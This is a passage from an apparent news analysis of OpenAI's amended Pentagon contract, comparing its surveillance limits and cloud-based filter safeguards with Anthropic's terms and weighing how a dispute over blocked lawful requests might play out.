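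The amendment brings OpenAI's terms much closer to Anthropic's, and on purchased data it appears to go beyond what the law requires. But it applies "consistent with applicable laws", so the department could argue that it prohibits only surveillance that is already illegal. The word "intentionally" could also exempt information about Americans that an agency collects while pursuing a foreign target.

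Tillipman doubts that the published extract gives OpenAI the separate right Anthropic had insisted on, to forbid uses that the law allows. The references to existing law would give OpenAI a claim only if the department broke one of the listed rules. The contract documents that The Intercept obtained in September 2026 are partly redacted, so they too show only part of the Pentagon's terms.

OpenAI puts more weight on its technical safeguards. It supplies the models only through the cloud, claims full discretion over the filters and other controls around them, and has staff with security clearances involved in the work. If the arrangement works as described, OpenAI could detect or block some forbidden uses that Anthropic could not see on the Pentagon's systems. Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to Anthropic's staff that leaked in early March. He later apologised for the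 memo's tone.

The safeguards could still bring OpenAI into the same dispute. If one of its filters blocked a request that the department's lawyers considered lawful, OpenAI would cite its discretion over the filters, and the department would cite its right to use the models for all lawful purposes. The published extract doesn't settle which claim would prevail. If the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 act survives, the department could also threaten to use the act against OpenAI, because a filter that blocks a government user's request denies a function of the product far more directly than a sentence in a usage policy does.
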